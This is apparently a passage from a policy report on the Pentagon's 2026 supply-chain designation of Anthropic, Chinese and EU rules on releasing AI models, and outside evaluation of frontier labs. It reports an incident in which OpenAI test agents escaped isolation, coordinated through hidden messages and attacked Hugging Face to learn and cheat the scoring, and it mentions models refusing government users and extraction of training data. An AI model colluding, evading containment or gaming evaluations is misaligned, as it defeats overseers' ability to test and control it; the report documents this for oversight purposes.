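| Origin | Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on defence networks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
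| Finding required | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency may postpone if the matter is urgent |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

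In March, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. Her injunction (Lin, 2026) left the department free to change suppliers lawfully. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

In her view, Section 3252 did not fit the facts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises her reasoning that the law concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a supplier that insists in good faith on its contract terms. The department's 2012 instructions had described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The section also gave Hegseth no power to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

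Lin also found the evidence thin. The government's only justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation or hide "backdoors" in it. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company had no such access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, which Michael based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for constitutionally protected speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond first.

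The Washington case went to three judges of the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the court's opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority's decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word had to mean something underhand, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed beside it. Katsas replied that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the company did so "with noble intentions". He wrote that the supplier's motive made no difference under section 4713.

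The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could change Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited times Claude had refused government users' requests. In the California case, the government's main example was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff had used the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

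Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly restricted model could shut down and make a military operation fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That fear is reasonable about any refusals trained into a model, but not about the usage policy, because a contract clause cannot stop software from running. The department tests each new version of Claude before using it and could look for unwanted refusals then.

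At the hearing in May, Henderson said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao, by contrast, called Claude "a fundamental black box". Her description applies equally to the models the department buys from Anthropic's competitors.

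### Where the rulings conflict

The rulings differ partly because the two statutes are worded differently. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). But the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, a question that does not depend on the wording of either law. Lin found that the government had retaliated for public criticism. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

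The sequence of events partly supports the majority. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he offered to drop it if Anthropic accepted the clause. But Amodei had been warning publicly about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons since January, and Michael's memo listed the company's dealings with the press among its reasons. Both motives were probably present. The legal test Lin applied was whether the government would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. The department would probably have stopped buying from such a company, but it seems much less likely that it would have forbidden every military contractor to deal with it.

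An agency could also use the majority's reading of "manipulate" against any other leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The agency would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would be enough, but the majority deferred heavily to the department on both points. Anthropic argues that the decision turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

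Anthropic also complains that it had no chance to respond before the designation took effect. It told the appeals court that it received the formal determination on 19 March, sixteen days after Hegseth signed it (Anthropic, 2026). The majority considered any procedural failings harmless because an earlier response would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to the petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That reasoning weakens the right to respond, since officials who have already made up their minds can always say a reply would have made no difference.

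On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, however.

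For now, the department and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's work. Contractors may still use it in their other business, and civilian agencies may buy it, because Lin struck down the wider bans. Even the narrower ban is expensive for Anthropic. Before Lin's first order, more than a hundred business customers had raised concerns about the measures with the company, which feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation because it saw the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company and was reluctant to manage military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

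### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Yet OpenAI's published terms look much like those Anthropic refused to give up. In its principles of 8 July 2026, OpenAI says that its defence contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems", or for high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes these terms and OpenAI's view that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

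The department may have accepted these limits because they are narrower than they sound. A ban on directing an autonomous weapon may still allow a model to suggest targets to a human operator. The limits could also restate what the department regards as existing law and policy, which would make them compatible with a clause allowing all lawful uses. Or the department may have trusted OpenAI more. A summary of principles is not enough to show which explanation is correct, because the effect of a limit depends on the contract's definitions and on who decides disputed cases.

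In an internal memo that the press published in March, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". He runs a competitor, so his view needs independent support. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Unlike Google's staff in 2018, they did not get their employers to withdraw.

### Who supervises military AI

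A clause allowing all lawful uses can cover use in fully autonomous weapons, because American law does not ban them. The main rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent. The Pentagon can also change the directive without a vote in Congress.

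Congress has required the department to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress's strongest power is to refuse to fund a programme, but it relies on the department for much of its information. Section 3252, for instance, requires the secretary to explain a designation to congressional committees. Hegseth wrote to them about Anthropic but did not describe any less intrusive measures he had considered.

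The department's inspector general can investigate with access to secrets that outsiders lack. The defence secretary can stop an investigation that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, but must tell Congress why. The president can also remove an inspector general. Trump dismissed the one at the Defense Department in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies.

The public learns much less about how the military uses AI. Civilian agencies have to publish a yearly list of how they use AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Journalists can request documents, but the government may withhold those that are properly classified. Fox News reported that the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions. Outsiders cannot check how long those humans had to decide or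 how often they rejected a model's advice.

Anthropic's lawsuit made public some information that officials would not have volunteered, including the terms of the company's usage policy and the emails between Michael and Amodei. Such disclosure depends on a supplier that has the will and the money to sue its customer.

### Elected officials or suppliers

Katsas wrote for the majority that in a republic, "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks of military AI. Voters choose the president, while a company's rules may reflect its commercial interests or its staff's opinions, and the company can change them without asking anyone, as Google did. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to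 a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of technology that soldiers depend on.

Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting is the best evidence for this objection. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander could plan an operation around such a call. If his account is accurate, the department had good reason to reject that arrangement and look for another supplier, but this does not show that it also needed to exclude Anthropic from its contractors' work.

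The argument from democracy is weaker when the executive decides alone and in secret. The "any lawful use" clause came from a memo by Hegseth, not from Congress. Much surveillance law also predates AI that can analyse millions of people's records at once. US agencies can buy location data and other personal information from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst could once study only a few people this way, but a capable model might profile almost everyone, and this could be lawful even though no legislature had considered it.

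Suppliers know what their models can do and where they fail, so they may recognise such a problem before Congress does. But they are poor at policing their customers. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and it got into trouble partly because one of its executives asked. After an overseas operation, the executive raised the use of Claude with a contractor that supplied operational software to the department. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael's memo still cited the executive's question as a sign of hostility. This may discourage some other suppliers from asking how their models are used.

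A supplier's refusal also does little to prevent the use it objects to if a competitor will take the contract. Its main value is to warn the public. Because Anthropic refused openly, Congress and voters learned in February 2026 that the department wanted no contractual limits on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance beyond existing law, and they could object before any such use began. Suppliers can give this warning only if they can refuse without losing their other customers, which the threat of a designation makes harder.

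Congress could write both of Anthropic's limits into law, or reject them, and its decision would bind the department whichever supplier it used. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents, but a supplier cannot report misuse it has no way of seeing. Only people with access to classified systems could check whether the department was obeying such a law. At present that task would fall mainly to the inspector general, whose investigations the defence secretary can stop.

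## How China and the European Union decide who may release models

The US government had no general law on releasing AI models in 2026, so it used letters, requests and purchasing terms. China and the European Union already had written rules. China requires many public AI services to pass an examination before they launch. The EU lets developers release models without permission but can penalise those who neglect the duties it imposes.

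### China's filing and security assessment

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. The first draft required a security assessment of every such service, but the final version requires one only for those "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). In practice, that includes most public chatbots, since people can ask them about politics.

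In China, the company that offers a generative AI service has to make two filings, one about the algorithm with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and one about the service with the regulator's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). A company that only connects its app to a model already on file needs a simpler registration.

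A national standard, which CSET has translated, describes the tests. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, among them incitement against the state, discrimination and disclosure of trade secrets. The company puts at least 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. It also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second group includes questions about China's history and political system, so a company cannot pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether. The Financial Times reported in 2024, citing unnamed people involved, that officials also questioned the models directly.

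These tests mostly concern what a model writes. They reveal little about whether it could break into a computer network.

The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the process. The table combines the totals in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) with two later notices from Digital Policy Alert, one for January and February (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and one for March and April.

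| Period | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to April 2026 | 120 | 95 |
| Total | 868 | 530 |

The lists leave out applications that failed or that companies withdrew, so nobody can calculate a rejection rate from them.

A company that uses its model only internally does not have to file, and neither does a university that only studies one. Publishing weights does not in itself count as a public service, so DeepSeek has to file the chatbot it runs for Chinese users but not the weights it uploads for anyone to download. Another company that builds a public chatbot in China on those weights does have to file.

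### Why China has allowed open weights

This arrangement lets the Chinese government control what its public reads while companies publish their models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese developers, who trailed the American leaders, gave up revenue by publishing weights but gained trust and users around the world. Foreign users also run the models on their own chips, which helps companies that cannot buy enough chips because of US export controls. According to Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models*, Beijing promotes open models to poorer countries as a tool for development.

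In the summer of 2026 the Chinese government seemed to be reconsidering. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some that the companies had not yet released. Two of them said the talks also covered open models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carried the report, also describes a public proposal from a group of Chinese legal experts. The proposal would require a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Developers either could not publish the most sensitive models or could offer them only within China.

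The ministry's draft rules of 16 October were milder. They would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that China prohibits or restricts from export. A developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model met any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance, safety or use.

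ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is estimated to have met the first test. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four models, including Kimi K3, meet the second test.

The two tests differ so much because many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for an earlier model, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion). That is a fifth of the computing threshold, but the model's size would still bring it under the rule. A developer could avoid the size test by making its next model slightly smaller.

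The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. New open releases would get "automatic licensing", which would let exports proceed on registration, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state-run Global Times. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models over the internet without a licence. The American letter of June 2026 treated such use as an export.

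The leniency has a limit. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists technologies that nobody could export even with a licence, including AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself. If officials decided that a powerful general model belonged in this category, its developer could not publish the weights.

Colville asks whether the automatic licences will be paperwork or a new means of control. The early evidence suggests paperwork. According to *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, a state-media account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. But the government had good reason to publicise cases that went smoothly. Public comment on the draft ran until 15 November. Until the ministries adopt a final list,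 exporters have to register but do not need the new licences.

Chinese companies therefore kept publishing weights in 2026, but the government began to learn of important releases in advance. Under the draft, the government would also grant licences automatically at first, but could later end automatic approval.

### Staff, takeovers and the armed forces

China has tried to keep AI expertise, which is harder to license than model weights, in the country by restricting travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує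 виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarised a second Bloomberg report, also from unnamed sources, that the spouses and children of some executives needed approval too.

Since 15 September 2026, a published regulation has also allowed the authorities to bar citizens from leaving China if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no maximum length for these bans (The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026)). Officials do not have to tell the person about a ban if notice could affect national security, so some people may learn of it only at the airport. The internet regulator said that the rules were not aimed at ordinary travellers (ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026)). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told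 AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses its powers only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

China also intervenes when foreigners buy AI companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a developer of AI agents that had started in China and moved to Singapore. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The Financial Times reported that two of the founders could not leave China during the investigation. China had used export rules for a similar purpose before. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China added algorithms to its export control list in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The October draft goes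 further by requiring companies to register a transfer of listed technology to a foreign owner before it happens.

These travel restrictions may backfire because they give ambitious engineers a reason to leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

Public evidence about ties between Chinese developers and the armed forces is less solid. When the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List, it said the company's research helped to modernise China's military. Z.ai said this had no factual basis. Reuters reported in June 2025 that an unnamed senior US official had accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting military and intelligence operations. Both accusations came from a rival government that did not publish its full evidence.

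Military use of a model does not prove that its developer cooperated. In 2024 Reuters described papers by Chinese military researchers who had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms forbade military use. China's army can download DeepSeek's weights just as easily. Contracts or shared staff would be better evidence of cooperation. A Chinese developer would also find it hard to refuse the state the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon, because a 2017 law requires organisations to assist intelligence work.

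### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any developer, European or foreign, that puts a model on the EU market. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models put on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

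The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU. It presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn US rule on model weights. By current estimates, China's largest models exceed the EU threshold, but DeepSeek's R1 does not. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

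A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects that argument, the provider must test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

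Open models get a partial exemption. If a developer publishes the weights under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share them, it does not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for other companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes a frontier model has the same duties as one that keeps its weights closed.

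The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exempts an army's own targeting system, but not a model sold to both armies and hospitals. It also excludes models built solely for scientific research, and research on any model before it reaches the market.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can order the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

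Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Commission has used these powers, because the Act does not require it to announce when it demands documents or evaluates a model. A fine would take longer, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Act's clearest effect on leading developers came before enforcement began, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

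### The two systems compared

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or duties | Many public services must complete filing before launch; weights published for download need no such filing | No permission needed; duties apply at and after release, and the Commission can intervene later |
| Criteria | Test standard published; reasons for individual travel limits are not | Threshold and grounds for designation published; providers' documentation largely confidential |
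| Right of appeal | General administrative law allows review and lawsuits, but security reviews of foreign investment are final | Providers can challenge decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine |
| Open research | Research outside the filing rules; published work outside the draft export rules | Pure research excluded; open models partly exempt unless they pose systemic risk |

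Both systems apply mainly when a model reaches the public. A developer that keeps its most capable model for its own staff largely avoids the Chinese filing rules and many of the European duties. This is a gap if the greatest danger comes from what a company does with a model before release.

Reading these laws also reveals little about how officials use their discretion. A Chinese office can delay a launch by asking for more tests, and a company that depends on the office's goodwill is unlikely to sue. Some instructions never become written rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In Europe, the Commission may hesitate to withdraw an American model that European businesses rely on, especially if the US government threatens to retaliate. Even if the Commission withdraws a model, it cannot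 recall weights that people have already downloaded.

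## Company secrecy and independent research

Chinese and European rules apply mainly once a developer offers a model to the public. Before that, the developer decides what outsiders may learn. In 2019 the leading companies still published most of their methods. By 2026 some offered their strongest models only to customers they had picked.

### From GPT-2 to chosen partners

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model may never have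 been very dangerous, or the delay may have helped, but there was no immediate release of the full model to compare with.

In February 2023 Meta tried to share its LLaMA models only with researchers, sending the weights to academics who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Every approved researcher had a complete copy, so a single leak could make the models public. That July Meta let anyone download the next version.

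In March 2023 OpenAI kept nearly all the technical details of GPT-4 secret, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was now holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

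In 2026 companies also began to restrict use of the models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to its Project Glasswing partners. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, though OpenAI said when it launched the model in September that it would loosen these limits through a programme called Daybreak. A security researcher outside Glasswing can test Fable 5, the guarded version of Mythos 5, and report cyber jailbreaks to Anthropic through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. But the researcher cannot find out what the model does without those guards. Researchers also cannot find out who qualifies as a "trusted partner" under the federal scheme for choosing early users, because it has no public criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out.

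### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is the clearest case of secrecy for safety, because the company did not yet sell access to its models. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos 5 cost it sales, which is some evidence that it believes the danger is real. But a company short of computing power may have other reasons to turn customers away.

The commercial motive is easier to document. Sutskever's remark and the accounts from Google DeepMind are evidence of it, as is Anthropic's treatment of its evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds the design of its models even from outside evaluators who work in its offices under binding confidentiality agreements, because they may also work for other companies. Such evaluators are unlikely to misuse a model, so a company that withholds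 information from them is more likely to be worried about rivals.

Companies sometimes withhold information for both commercial and safety reasons. In November 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed much of the explanation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would also give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The safety argument is plausible, since a method that speeds up one developer could speed up a race. Outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the removed passages, and McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

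### What companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model and give a point for each thing the company discloses. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows, for example, that a company gets a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can block it.

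| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | Meta, 54 | BigCode, 85 | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Amazon, 12 | Adept, 33 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

The fall in scores in 2025 overstates the growth of secrecy, because the researchers changed many of the questions and scored a different set of companies. Comparisons within a single year are more reliable. In 2025 the three highest scores went to companies that sell mainly to other businesses, and without IBM the average would have been 36. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports, so the index partly measures the effort companies put into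 reporting. It does not measure whether an outsider can test the model.

University researchers could rarely repeat a leading company's work even if the company published everything. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting computers. In 2024 Princeton University bought 300 Nvidia H100s for research on language models, while Meta planned to own 350,000 by the end of the year. Much good research needs only a few chips, but universities cannot train a frontier model to study how a dangerous behaviour arises.

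### What researchers think of limits

Many researchers accept some limits on publication. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 people who had presented work at leading machine-learning conferences. About 59 per cent agreed that institutions should review research for possible harms before publishing it. While 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

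Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) separately surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States and found that 38 per cent felt positive about working on projects funded by the Defense Department and 24 per cent felt negative. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Only about one in six of the people Zhang's team approached replied, and they may have cared more about ethics than those who didn't.

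### What outside researchers need

Ordinary customers can find some of a model's flaws by sending it requests and reading its answers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing. But customers cannot switch off a model's safeguards, compare it with earlier stages of training, or read its raw reasoning, the unedited text it generates while working on a problem. OpenAI has let selected groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

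Researchers also need protection from the companies they study. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, so a developer can close the account of a researcher who tests them this way. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. That October the US Copyright Office declined to exempt such research from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the companies' own terms were the main obstacle to the research.

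Even excellent access does not guarantee a reliable answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether test results hold outside the test.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and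 the terms they worked under.

OpenAI agreed to seven questions, including one it had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. The investigators could not use the main model involved, which OpenAI had never released and had locked away after the attack.

OpenAI first gave them two days and about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and brought the total to about 1,300 records. These were far too many to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that the model lied to them but could not rule it out.

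METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Its private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had disclosed any other removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. They admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting, but they stood by their findings.

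The public learned much more than it would have from OpenAI alone, but not the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations, which could take weeks or months, to determine whether particular training runs encouraged such behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

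Outsiders can sometimes check a model's work without access to the model. The Next Web reported that OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the claimed theorem, but does not have to trust OpenAI. The company warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

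Correct proofs in the manuscripts are better evidence about mathematics than about how far ahead OpenAI's private model was. Solving 722 problems out of 800 would show far more capability than solving 722 out of 80,000, so outsiders would need to know how many problems the model attempted. They would also need to know how much computing each proof took and how much help people gave.

### Evaluators inside the companies

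On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consultancy Accenture as its first partner. The two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

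Accenture is a doubtful choice as Anthropic's independent evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

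METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, comes closer to the pledge. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly object to. Other evaluators get less than this. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

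On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the published terms of several arrangements.

| Evaluators | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
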